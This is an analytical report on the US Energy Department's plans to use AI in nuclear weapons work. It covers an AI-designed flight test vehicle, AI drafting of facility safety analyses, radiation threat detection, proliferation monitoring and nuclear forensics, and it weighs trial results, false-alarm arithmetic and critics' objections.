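NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide on 24 June 2026, a flight test vehicle it called the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform. The three weapons laboratories built it with the Kansas City plant. A flight test vehicle carries instruments instead of a warhead and records the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target.

The largest version is a metal cone 11 feet (3.4 metres) tall. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* says engineers used AI to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, decide where to put sensors and power equipment, and improve its resistance to heat and stress. They then printed all seven nested pieces of the body at once, from a nickel-based alloy, in less than six days.

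In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said the team connected an AI model to its existing simulation tools. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without overheating. The AI then ran simulations, compared the results and offered several options. Engineers would normally set up each simulation by hand, and Turner said the change left them more time for actual engineering.

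The physics still came from conventional simulation, with Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer modelling heat flow and vibration. SIGNAL Media calls the AI model "OpenAI Version 3", which probably means OpenAI's o3. Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, wrote that the laboratories ran a licensed commercial model on classified computers with no outside connection, and that its built-in restrictions were specially configured for national security work.

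Sandia says the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, a process that normally takes about two years. That makes the project nearly five times faster than usual. NNSA says it was seven times faster, but may be measuring something else, since it compares the project with "traditional manufacturing". Both say the cost was 15 times lower. The work began before President Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission in late November, so only part of it can be credited to the programme.

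NNSA gave no dollar figures and did not say which earlier vehicles it used for comparison. Turner said the team has data for such comparisons, so NNSA could presumably publish at least some of them. NNSA also did not report the savings from AI and 3D printing separately. Printing seven pieces together would have saved time even if people had done all the design work. To measure AI's contribution, NNSA would need to compare Aires Tide with a vehicle that engineers designed by hand and printed on the same machine.

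In May 2026 the team flight-tested two smaller versions, at least one of them half-size, by dropping them from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over Utah. It recovered one. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 metres per second. A warhead from an intercontinental missile enters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000 metres per second, with more than 200 times as much energy per kilogram. The drops could test the controls, sensors and structure, but could not show that the design survives the heat of reentry.

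Even so, Aires Tide is evidence for part of DOE's plan. It shows that an AI model can operate the laboratories' engineering software and produce designs that people can build and fly. It also addresses the shortage of flight tests in warhead programmes. The W80-4 team had to use an aeroplane to imitate its missile's flight when the Air Force could not supply a prototype in time. Cheap test vehicles could give engineers data sooner, as the Atrax flight did.

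Aires Tide is much weaker evidence about warhead production. The team made a few vehicles and did not have to show that a plant could make hundreds of identical ones. The vehicle has no nuclear material and does not have to work after 30 years in storage. The partners NNSA named did not include Pantex, which assembles warheads, or Y-12, which makes uranium parts. Sandia calls the vehicle a concept demonstrator that is "not for production".

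Turner said that getting the laboratories to communicate and share design files was more of a challenge than the technology, and this may be the most relevant lesson for the handoff. If this was hard for four sites working on a simple vehicle, connecting all eight for a complete warhead will be much harder.

### The arguments over speed

NNSA argues that a slow weapons complex lets rivals gain an advantage before the United States can respond. Williams wants "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already planned, soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions. He argues that rivals will see less point in introducing a novel weapon if the United States can quickly field a tailored one in response. In his view, the country is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, centred on science and manufacturing, but not in an arms race.

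CGSR, a policy centre at Livermore, makes a broader version of the case in *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025). It cites the congressionally appointed Strategic Posture Commission, which concluded in 2023 that the country needed more than modern copies of old weapons. Livermore would do much of the work, so the centre has an interest in the outcome, but the commission's concern about facing two large nuclear rivals at once is widely shared. Faster production could even support a smaller arsenal, because a country that can replace warheads quickly needs fewer spares.

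Critics doubt that rivals would respond with restraint, and Greg Mello's objection that new warheads provoke other countries to build more applies here too. In *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, Major Daniel McGinnis-Welsh of the US Air Force warns of an unsustainable arms race. He blames an American habit of pursuing new technology without a coherent strategy, which he calls "bootstrapping". He does not oppose modernization and supports a balanced force of advanced weapons. His objection would apply to a plan that made new weapons easier to produce before anyone had decided what they were for.

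Another objection is that more precise and "proportional" weapons may look more usable in a crisis. In *Gambling on Armageddon*, Wilson, Preble and Ruiz (2025) argue that current US policies undercut deterrence and lower the threshold for nuclear war. Supporters reply that these weapons deter because they look usable, since an enemy may not believe that a president would answer a limited attack with a very large bomb. McGinnis-Welsh considers limited nuclear war impractical, in which case weapons designed for it would have little use.

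Arms control would also become harder. Past agreements mainly limited things other countries could count, such as missiles and bombers. Inspectors could not easily count computer models and flexible factories that can produce a new warhead on demand, and neither side would let the other examine its design software.

Williams's argument depends on rivals believing that the United States can move this fast. NNSA has an interest in convincing them, and the day after announcing Aires Tide, it displayed the vehicle on the National Mall in Washington. But a rival convinced by the display also has a reason to prepare for American weapons that do not exist yet.

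## Safety reviews at weapons plants and laboratories

A plant cannot start making a new part until the Department of Energy (DOE) accepts that the work is safe. DOE proposes using AI to speed up the analysis and paperwork behind that decision in the challenge "Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise", and aims to cut planning and documentation time by more than half. The July list has no separate successor to this challenge. DOE has also been rewriting many of the rules that the AI would have to apply.

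### How a safety basis is made

A safety basis is the approved analysis and set of controls under which a hazardous nuclear facility may operate. According to the Department of Energy's (DOE) summary of the federal rules, the contractor that runs the facility must write the safety basis by analysing the facility, the work and the hazards, and then identifying the conditions, safe boundaries and controls that will protect workers, the public and the environment. DOE reviews the result and decides whether to approve it. Each year after that, the contractor sends DOE either an updated analysis or a letter stating that nothing has changed, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

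Changes to a working facility go through a check called the unreviewed safety question process. The contractor asks whether the change could make a known accident more likely or more harmful, or cause a kind of accident that the approved analysis does not cover. If not, the contractor can go ahead. Otherwise DOE has to approve the change first.

Suppose a team that handles plutonium in a glovebox wants to dry parts on a small electric hot plate. The approved analysis doesn't cover a heat source in that box, so the contractor has to do a new one.

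Analysts begin by listing the hazards. The plate could ignite a rag, a rubber glove or fine plutonium shavings. They then work through the accidents that could follow, such as a fire that burns through a glove and sends plutonium smoke into the room. A standard formula estimates how much plutonium would escape in a form that people could inhale:

release = material at risk × fraction damaged × fraction made airborne × fraction fine enough to inhale × fraction that leaks out

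Suppose the box holds 1,000 grams of plutonium and the fire reaches all of it. If 0.05% becomes airborne and half of that is fine enough to inhale, the room contains 0.25 grams of breathable plutonium. If the building's filters let through a thousandth of that, 0.00025 grams gets outside.

Next, the analysts choose controls. They might add a switch that limits the plate's temperature, ban rags from the box, install automatic fire suppression and rely on the existing filters. DOE requires several layers of protection, so that a single failure does not release radioactive material. The contractor then submits the analysis to a DOE official called the safety basis approval authority.

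Starting a new activity at one of the more hazardous facilities can also require a readiness review. The Department of Energy (DOE) says the contractor should notify it at least 90 days before that review begins. Once the work begins, DOE's enforcement focuses on whether the contractor is following the safety basis.

### Drafting a document and judging a hazard

DOE wants language models and agents to read the safety requirements, "automate safety analyses and documentation", and continuously write work plans that account for risk. Agents would also set up and run large batches of simulations. The table shows how these tools could apply to each step.

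| Step | What the AI could do | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Search rules, records and accident reports for similar equipment | Whether the list matches what is really in the room |
| Analyse accidents | Run and compare thousands of simulated fires | Which accidents to simulate and which assumptions to trust |
| Choose controls | Find controls that worked in similar cases | Whether they will work in this building |
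| Obtain approval | Draft the request and gather the evidence | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Check later changes | Compare each proposal with the approved analysis | Whether a change that looks minor matters |

The work in the middle column is slow and tedious, and analysts can check much of it against the original documents. But the judgments often depend on facts that are not in any document. In the hot plate example, the figure of a thousandth assumes that the filters work. If soot has damaged them so badly that they let everything through, the release is 1,000 times larger. Someone has to test the filters to find out, because a language model can describe them equally fluently whether or not they work.

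DOE does not clearly distinguish between running safety calculations that an engineer has chosen and choosing which calculations to run. Its phrase "automate safety analyses" could mean either. Choosing is riskier to automate, because if the software overlooks a possible accident, nobody will add controls for it.

DOE promises that the system will "support expert oversight", but it does not name a point at which a person must approve the next step, although it does so in the challenge on experiments. Federal rules still require DOE to approve the safety basis. Contractors normally approve everyday work plans, so a missing approval step would matter most for those plans.

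The time target also covers only planning and documentation. If the hot plate took ten months from request to first use, and planning and documentation took four of them, halving those four months would save two, or 20% of the total. Buying and testing equipment, training workers and waiting for DOE's decision would take as long as before.

### Trials on reactor documents

The published trials of AI for DOE safety documents concern civilian reactors, and there are no public results from a weapons plant. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed trial in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*. Their team at Idaho National Laboratory used a Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical reactor at a real reactor test facility.

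The tool divided the work among agents that searched for information, wrote and reviewed. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, because the government cloud service had not yet approved newer ones. The team gave the tool design descriptions, engineering calculations and official guidance.

Nuclear safety analysts judged the chapter an acceptable first draft and estimated that it would save about 50% of the time it takes to write one by hand. The estimate matches DOE's target for the weapons complex, but nobody checked it by timing two teams doing the same job.

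The draft also contained serious errors:

- It described safety systems that belong to other types of reactor.
- It gave a reactor power of 600 megawatts for a facility that can host at most 20.
- It included parts of the agents' conversations with each other.

In a separate test on one section, the tool gave the limit on leaks from the containment building as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second instead of 5,500. Anyone who tested the building against the wrong number could pass it even if it leaked at almost twice the correct limit.

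Newer models did better. Sinha Roy and colleagues gave the same section to GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both got the leak limit right. On a five-point quality scale, Claude averaged 5, GPT-5.2 3.3 and the Microsoft tool 2.5. This suggests that many of the errors came from an outdated model. Classified networks could have the same problem if approvals of new models there are slow.

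When the team set the tool to use loosely related source passages, it added features that are common at nuclear sites but not clearly supported by this site's documents. Such errors are hard to catch because they are plausible.

The chapter described the plant in general terms and gave an overview of its safety case. The tool did not have to work out which accidents could happen or whether the controls would stop them, so the trial provides evidence about its drafting but little about its judgment.

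In March 2026, DOE announced another trial involving two national laboratories, Microsoft and the AI company Everstar. According to the Department of Energy (2026), the team used AI to convert a DOE safety analysis into licensing documents for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the software produced 208 pages in about a day, which would normally take a team four to six weeks. An expert reviewer considered the result "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document" (a first version).

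On those figures, drafting was at least 20 times faster, while the Idaho analysts expected it to be only twice as fast. The tasks differed, since the Everstar software started from a finished analysis. DOE's comparison also covers only producing the document, whereas the Idaho estimate included time for experts to correct the draft. Checking may soon take most of the time, and DOE's next priority is a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, according to Nuclear News.

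Some critics want to stop this work. Drawing on a report by Guerra and Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that even tiny errors can compromise safety limits, and that language models tend to overgeneralize scientific conclusions. The wrong leak limit is a good example of what worries them. But people make mistakes in these documents too, and the Idaho team had no human-written chapter in the same format for comparison. A ban would also prevent people from using the software to look for errors in human drafts, which seems one of its safer uses.

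### The proposed safeguards

DOE names several things it must build "to move faster safely", including a digital collection of rules in which users can trace every passage to its source. Different sites may be working under different versions of the same rule, which will make the collection harder to build. When DOE cancels an order, a contractor remains bound by the old requirements until someone changes its contract. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that DOE revised or cancelled about 58 directives in August, 34 of which are in the laboratory's contract. The software would therefore need each site's contract as well as the latest rules.

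DOE also wants ways to test what the AI produces. Sinha Roy and colleagues found no objective standard for judging AI-written nuclear safety documents, and the same prompt can produce a different text each time. One option would be to plant known errors in old, approved analyses and count how many the software finds. That would test how well it catches errors, but not whether it can notice a hazard the original analysts missed.

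The other safeguards are access controls and audit logs. Access controls matter because a safety analysis can reveal how much dangerous material a plant holds and where. Logs would help investigators work out how a mistake happened, though probably only after someone had noticed it.

### Whether the rules are the problem

DOE calls existing policies "mostly well-intended" but "no longer compatible with the urgency" of NNSA's production work. In the same entry, it promises faster reviews "while maintaining rigorous safety standards".

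Both statements could be true if the delay comes from looking up rules, copying information between forms and waiting for documents, because software could speed up that work without weakening any requirement. If the requirements themselves cause the delay, AI will only help contractors meet them sooner, and DOE would have to change them to get the speed it wants. DOE does not identify any policy it considers incompatible, or any warhead part that a safety review delayed.

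Slow reviews can do harm, as DOE points out. If approval of a safer machine takes a year, workers spend that year using the old one. Sinha Roy and colleagues also call safety documentation a "critical constraint" on new reactors. But GAO attributed delays in the plutonium programme mostly to construction and staffing.

Recent fires at Los Alamos suggest a different problem, which faster paperwork would not fix. Horwath (2026) reported in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* that a June fire in the plutonium building was the fourth preventable glovebox fire since 2023, and that most gloveboxes there lack the required automatic fire suppression.

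### DOE's rewrite of its safety rules

DOE has also been changing the requirements. In May 2026 a Los Alamos official, Mark Davis, told the county council that the department was reviewing about 80 internal orders under Project Velocity to speed up nuclear weapons work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). DOE later renamed the project the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative and released the first changes on 13 August.

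One of the new orders, the Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2026), replaced a 2012 version and covers NNSA sites. It still requires contractors to use safety analyses to choose controls, but it allows alternatives to the listed technical standards if the safety basis approval authority agrees. That official must also decide most exemption requests within 14 days of receiving a substantially complete request.

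If AI drafting multiplies the requests, these officials could face the same overload as physicists who approve AI-planned experiments, but they would also have a deadline. DOE would then need more reviewers, or would have to let them refuse a request just because they had run out of time.

In January, DOE proposed removing several parts of its worker health and safety regulations to support reactor testing, according to AIHA's *DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health, Safety Regulations* (2026).

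Two senior Democrats, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, asked DOE's acting inspector general on 20 November to investigate the August changes. Their letter, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, cites 46 revised and four cancelled directives, slightly fewer than Berkeley Lab's figure. They fear the changes weaken safety protections and end standardized reporting of incidents and injuries. If they are right about the reporting, the AI plan would also work less well, because software that searches for past accidents needs consistent records of them.

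### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the only federal agency that checks safety at these sites independently of DOE, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Its main power is to issue formal recommendations, which DOE may reject but must answer publicly, as ExchangeMonitor explains. The board can't fine a contractor or shut down a plant.

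The Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It fell to two in early 2025. Acting chairman Thomas Summers's term ended that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The Board still had one member in August 2026. After a year without a quorum, it can essentially offer only nonbinding advice, The Spokesman-Review reported. DOE could always reject the Board's recommendations, so in practice the Board has lost the power to make DOE explain its reasons in public.

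The agency's technical staff are still working. Before leaving, Summers gave senior staff the authority to require reports from DOE. In September 2026 the staff reported that an underground waste site in New Mexico had narrowly avoided two accidents in August, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026).

The Board's chair told Congress in summer 2026 that officials had denied the Board unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities and access to operational databases, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), an article about the Nevada test site.

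The dispute is directly relevant to the Genesis proposal, which would move safety evidence from documents into connected databases and AI tools. DOE promises a "fully auditable record", but an inspector could not audit it without access to the system. Giving the Board's staff access to the AI's sources, test results and logs would be an inexpensive way to make the promise more credible.

### Objections from campaign groups

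Tri-Valley CAREs, which monitors Livermore, has published the most detailed objections to this part of Genesis, and the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability carries the same text on its website. Both groups campaign against much of what NNSA does. They took up the issue after Livermore was chosen in July to lead ten Genesis projects.

Tri-Valley CAREs worries that an AI tool could miss a hazard, rely on outdated records, or sound more certain than it should. Workers might then get the wrong protective equipment, or supervisors might allow a job they should have stopped. The Idaho trial produced similar errors, though experts caught them while reviewing the draft.

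Tri-Valley CAREs is also concerned about secrecy. Residents and their lawyers rely on environmental documents, safety analyses and meeting minutes to challenge DOE's decisions. If DOE's reasoning is instead contained in classified data, commercial software and unpublished AI output, they will have less to examine. The group wants clear limits on when sites may use AI, independent checks, records of uncertainty, and someone accountable when an AI-assisted recommendation is wrong. It also asks whether Genesis will require changes to the safety basis of any Livermore building.

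Tri-Valley CAREs' *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity* also disputes the laboratories' case for fewer rules. It reports that the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore complained in January 2026 that DOE tends to add rules after an incident and then finds them hard to remove. The group replies that those incidents were often serious accidents that exposed real weaknesses. Both points are reasonable, since a rule can be adopted for good reason and later become outdated. AI might help by linking each rule to the accident that led to it, so that officials know what protection they would lose before they cancel it.

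According to the same account, the weapons laboratories' directors were interested in using AI-enabled analysis where hazards are low enough. DOE's proposal in the Genesis entry is less cautious, because it includes AI for "high-hazard facilities" and sets no such limit.

DOE does not appear to have answered the groups directly. Its closest reply is *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), the August announcement of the new directives. In it, DOE says it is acting on three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO and others to simplify its rules, and keeping "strong protections for DOE workers, the public, the environment". The announcement does not mention AI.

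## Detecting threats, tracing material and finding secret programmes

The other three NNSA challenges on the February list cover emergency response, secret weapons programmes and nuclear forensics. All three concern weapons and material held by others, and a mistake could send police, inspectors or even armed forces after the wrong people.

### The emergency teams

The scientists and technical experts in NNSA's Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) respond to nuclear and radiological emergencies, including terrorist threats. They work with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the military and other agencies, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. NEST also helps train regional FBI teams to secure and disable a device themselves.

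In "Accelerating Nuclear Threat Assessment, Preparedness, and Response", the Department of Energy says NEST relies on manual review and on AI models that cannot adapt well enough as new data arrive. It proposes a system that would combine readings from radiation and environmental sensors with simulations and intelligence reports.

If a sensor near a port picked up an unusual gamma-ray signal, the system might identify the radioactive substance, look for a medical shipment that could explain it, and simulate where the wind would carry contamination if the source were a bomb. It would then show officials several scenarios and estimate the risk in each. In the February version, people would have to approve the next step.

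DOE promises to cut the time from detection to response "from days to hours". It cites no exercise or past incident to support this, and it does not define when that period starts or ends. If teams now spend days interpreting data, software could save much of that time, but it would not shorten the journey to the site or the work of disabling a device.

The Department of Energy told Congress that NEST put off some training in fiscal year 2026 and does not expect to be fully ready again until midway through fiscal year 2027. The department requested $321 million for NEST for 2027, a fifth more than the year before, partly to resume replacing the team's equipment.

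DOE wants the system to learn continuously, which would make it harder to test because new data may change its answers after an evaluator has approved it. DOE could reduce this risk by letting a copy learn in the background and giving it to responders only after it passed the same tests as the old version.

In July, the U.S. Department of Energy added "semi-autonomous drones and robotics" that would survey contested areas, take samples and report back. These machines could keep people away from radiation or hostile forces. The department does not define "semi-autonomous" or make clear which decisions a drone could make without an operator. The tasks it lists all involve gathering information, not disabling a device or using force.

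### Rare events and false alarms

The Department of Energy also promises fewer false alarms. These are a serious problem because many harmless things are radioactive, including some building materials and patients who have recently had certain medical treatments. *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments* (2026) explains that searching a city is especially hard because the natural background varies widely and a moving detector passes a source quickly. Researchers often train detection software on simulated searches because machine learning needs many examples.

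Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that detectors check a million vehicles and exactly one carries material for a bomb. The detectors raise an alarm for 99% of dangerous vehicles and for only 0.1% of harmless ones. They will almost certainly catch the dangerous vehicle, but they will also stop about 1,000 harmless ones:

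chance that an alarm is real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

An officer responding to one of these alarms would therefore have about a one in 1,000 chance of finding the material.

Combining several kinds of data could help. Suppose a second check, perhaps of shipping records, flags 90% of dangerous vehicles and 1% of harmless ones, and officers stop only vehicles that both checks flag. The table compares this approach with the original detector alone and with a detector that has a tenth of its false-alarm rate.

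| Arrangement | Expected false alarms | Chance of catching the dangerous vehicle | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% |
| Detector with a tenth of the false-alarm rate | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| Original detector and second check | 10 | 89% | 8% |

The second check removes 99% of the false alarms, which would save a great deal of police time. But more than nine in ten of the remaining alarms are false, and the chance of missing the dangerous vehicle rises from 1% to 11%.

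The calculation also assumes that errors in the two checks are independent. But a legitimate shipment of medical isotopes might both set off the detector and look unusual in the shipping records. Such overlap would make the real improvement smaller than the table shows.

DOE's promise of fewer false alarms is therefore plausible, but officials could not conclude from it that an alarm was real. They would need to know how often the system raises false alarms and how many threats it misses by raising fewer alarms, and DOE gives neither figure.

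### The search for secret weapons programmes

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. They visit declared sites, use seals and cameras, and review operating records, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025). Governments with advanced intelligence services add satellite images and intercepted signals, which they often share with international bodies.

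NNSA supports the IAEA and develops detection technology for the US government. For 2027, the Department of Energy requested $296 million for research on detecting foreign weapons programmes. It also plans about 10,000 technical reviews of export licence applications to help stop sensitive equipment from reaching weapons programmes.

The hardest part is finding sites that a country has not declared. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and its discovery led to wider inspection powers in countries that agree to them. Allison and Herzog explain that a country can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, so monitors concentrate on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium. That work usually needs large facilities or releases traces that instruments can detect.

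In "Safeguarding Nuclear Materials from Proliferation Threats", the Department of Energy proposes AI models and agents that would search satellite images, sensor readings, public information and government data for suspicious patterns in near real time. A new building, an unusual purchase and a change in heat output might each have an innocent explanation, but together they deserve a closer look. The system would produce "analyst-ready evidence packages", each with a confidence score. Analysts would review the packages, and policymakers would decide whether to use diplomacy, enforcement or neither.

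These scores, like the fusion ignition forecast, would be hard to check because there have been few secret weapons programmes, each was different, and analysts might never learn whether a suspicion they dropped was correct.

### Machine learning for proliferation detection

Published work on detection mostly covers narrower tasks than the one DOE proposes. In an older project, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, and the research group C4ADS searched trade data for risky nuclear commerce. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* reports that machine learning could pick out 50 new leads from more than four million records. Fifty leads are few enough for people to examine.

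The project also found that automatic data preparation could save analysts hundreds of hours and help them identify twice as many potentially high-risk companies and other entities as earlier manual work. These were leads for further review. The result shows that software can narrow a search, but it does not show how many of the leads involved illegal trade.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have tried to learn about reactors from existing environmental stations that measure gases and heat. The laboratory says the method could supplement expensive fieldwork. Coal plants also cause distinct anomalies in this kind of data, so software would have to identify the type of plant responsible as well as detect the anomaly.

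Other researchers want to detect when someone diverts material from inside a reactor. *Detection of Diversion in a Realistic Heat Pipe Microreactor* (Williams, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) applies supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The researchers chose microreactors because operators could deploy many of them in remote places, which would strain inspection resources. Because this kind of reactor is so new, the examples of diversion would have to come from simulations or staged tests, and a real diverter might act differently from those examples.

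One alternative is to learn what normal operation looks like and flag anything different. *Autonomous anomaly detection of proliferation in the AGN-201 nuclear reactor digital twin* (2025) does this with a model of a small research reactor. Its method, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags readings that are isolated after only a few splits. It needs no examples of cheating, but it cannot distinguish a diversion from a broken sensor. The paper presents it as an additional layer of safeguards, which seems sensible.

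Machine learning might also help verify claims about very small nuclear tests, like those the United States accuses China of conducting. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes models that estimate the energy released by fission in tests with yields below one ton of TNT, using the relative sizes of peaks in the gamma-ray spectra of radioactive debris. Models based on decision trees worked best. The training data were 66 million simulated spectra covering many kinds of test and measurement.

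The researchers had no experimental data to check the models against. Even a small amount would help them adapt the method to real debris, but someone would first need access to that debris, which a country that wanted to hide a test would be unlikely to provide.

Allison and Herzog worry that AI may help those who build weapons secretly more than those who try to detect them. They represent the contest with an index, RAI = P − D, where P is the ability to evade detection and D is the ability to detect. They start P at 20 and D at 50, which gives an index of −30 and means detection is ahead. In their model, P rises smoothly as commercial technology improves, while D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis.

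The index's starting values and growth rates are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog say it is not a forecast. It is useful for showing that detection could improve every few years and still fall behind. They acknowledge the more optimistic view that states may struggle to absorb new technology into a weapons programme, but think general-purpose AI will be easier to adopt than specialized equipment.

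They also warn that promising detection software may sit unused for years because of commercial secrecy, slow validation or countries' concerns about sovereignty. The warning applies to the Genesis proposal because it depends on moving data between agencies and classified networks. A better model would not help much if the agencies could not agree to share the data it needs.

### Tracing material to its source

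Nuclear forensics begins after someone seizes smuggled material or sets off a nuclear device. NNSA's specialists can analyse seized material, collect debris from the ground after an explosion, and use their knowledge of US weapons to work out the general design of the device. They compare samples with a national archive of nuclear materials, which NNSA is still developing.

The laboratories share this work with law enforcement agencies, and other parts of the government interpret the findings and decide whom to blame, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Scientists Investigate Use of AI to Speed Analysis of Nuclear Materials* (2025).

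In "Strengthening Deterrence Through Attribution of Nuclear and Radiological Signatures", the Department of Energy (DOE) proposes an AI system that would combine microscope images, particle shapes and radiation measurements. It would use inverse modelling, working backwards from the material to the processes that could have produced it. The system would suggest a likely origin, help specialists reconstruct the material or device, and provide portable tools for a first assessment on site. DOE says this would remove delays of several days in processing samples and reporting results.

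Analysing debris from an explosion quickly is difficult because it contains many elements in several chemical forms, and chemists have to separate them before they can measure some of them properly. Nic Uhnak, a chemist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, compares the job to working out where the ingredients of a baked cake came from. His team used AI and cloud computing to calculate the strength of certain chemical bonds, which could help chemists decide which separations to do first.

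The calculations used 230 advanced NVIDIA chips and covered just one step in a long analysis. Uhnak called the study "a baby step", but an important one.

### How well the forensic models work

The most detailed recent results concern identifying radioactive isotopes. Each isotope emits gamma rays at particular energies, which appear as peaks in a spectrum, but peaks from different isotopes can overlap. *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP* (Emmons, Truax and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on about 1,600 real spectra from forensic research at Pacific Northwest to identify which of 65 isotopes were present in each sample.

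The best model scored 0.97 on a measure that combines missed isotopes and false identifications, where 1 is perfect. Standard commercial software scored 0.84. The team then tried both on 123 spectra from more recent work:

| | Best machine-learning model | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of isotopes present that it found | 92% | 97% |
| Share of its identifications that were correct | 92% | 68% |
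| Combined score | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The model was much better overall because it gave far fewer false identifications, but it missed more of the isotopes present. An analyst could use it to shorten the list of candidates and then check the isotopes it had rejected. Using it alone would be riskier, since a missed isotope might be the important one.

The models did well partly because they learned which isotopes usually occur together, but this can mislead them when a sample is unusual. In one sample, they reported yttrium-93, which the analysis had not detected, because isotopes that often accompany it were present. They also sometimes missed cadmium-109 in samples with a lot of radioactive silver, a combination that appeared in fewer than ten of the 1,600 training samples. Debris from an unfamiliar device could contain many such rare combinations.

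Experts also had to review and fit the peaks before the model could use them, so the test automated only one part of the job. Repeating the few real examples of rare isotopes during training made the models worse at handling new samples. Emmons and colleagues think realistic simulated spectra could help with these isotopes.

Other studies use the shapes of uranium particles, which can indicate how the material was processed. Human analysts often disagree about these shapes. Petrocelli, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning Neural Networks for Nuclear Forensic Image Morphology*, trained neural networks on 1,906 electron microscope images of 13 classes of uranium compound. The best network reached a balanced accuracy of 94% and the simplest reached 77%. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, regardless of how many images it has.

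A less complex method did much worse on a dataset of the same size. *Uranium chemical compound classification using sub-images and statistical machine learning* (Lambert, Borghetti and Bickley, 2026) describes software that measures features of the particles and uses them to classify the particles. The software was right 56% of the time overall, but its balanced accuracy was only 39.6%. The gap suggests that it did worse on the less common compounds.

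The particles in that study were all pure compounds, while a seized sample could be a mixture. Identifying a compound also would not by itself identify the country it came from, because more than one plant may use the same process. These studies support using AI to help with parts of a forensic investigation, but provide little evidence that it could identify the source of a bomb.

NNSA is shifting its nuclear forensics spending from research towards operational use. For 2027, the Department of Energy requested $83 million for operational nuclear forensics, up 32%, and $30 million for forensic research, down 21%. The department wants to turn laboratory methods into tools that teams can use in the field.

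### Attribution and the threat of retaliation

The forensics challenge also has a deterrent purpose. A terrorist group may not fear retaliation, but a government that might supply it with nuclear material probably would. If that government expects investigators to trace the material, it has a strong reason to refuse and to guard its stocks well. The Department of Energy makes this argument in its budget request, saying forensics dissuades states from helping such groups "either wittingly or unwittingly".

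In the February challenge, the Department of Energy says deterrence depends on "the very real threat of American retaliation". In July, the department was more specific, linking attribution to retaliation after "a nuclear detonation of unknown origin". A mistaken attribution could lead the United States to attack an uninvolved country while the real attackers remained free. If that country had nuclear weapons, it might respond with them.

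A correct analysis of the material could also point to the wrong culprit, because thieves might have stolen the plutonium or a government might have lost track of it years earlier. Forensics can help establish where the material came from, but investigators need other evidence to show who used it.

Gaps in the archive of samples create another risk. Suppose the archive covers nine of ten possible sources. If the material came from the tenth, a model that has to pick from the nine will always name the wrong one. It may also give that answer a high probability, because it compares the nine only with each other. The system therefore needs to be able to return "unknown", and officials need to accept that result.

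In some emergencies, learning about the device within hours might help investigators find a second one or choose better protection for rescue workers. Early results could also rule out a suspect and prevent a hasty attack. Retaliation can usually wait, because the threat of it deters governments if they expect investigators to identify them eventually. DOE promises faster "policy and response decisions" without distinguishing between these uses.

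### Lin's warning and the February safeguards

Herbert Lin, the Stanford researcher who said nobody is proposing to let AI launch nuclear weapons, does worry about using it to evaluate attacks. He told Scientific American that many people "think that AI is an oracle that can tell you truth". He said it cannot. His warning applies to attribution, where leaders under great pressure would want a clear answer and might not be able to check it.

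DOE did recognize in February that these systems could be wrong. It called for several safeguards, which would help in different ways:

| February safeguard | Challenge | What it could do | In the July version of that challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval that auditors can check | Emergency response | Stop the system from acting by itself | No |
| Red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the system fail | Emergency response and nonproliferation | Reveal weaknesses before an emergency | No |
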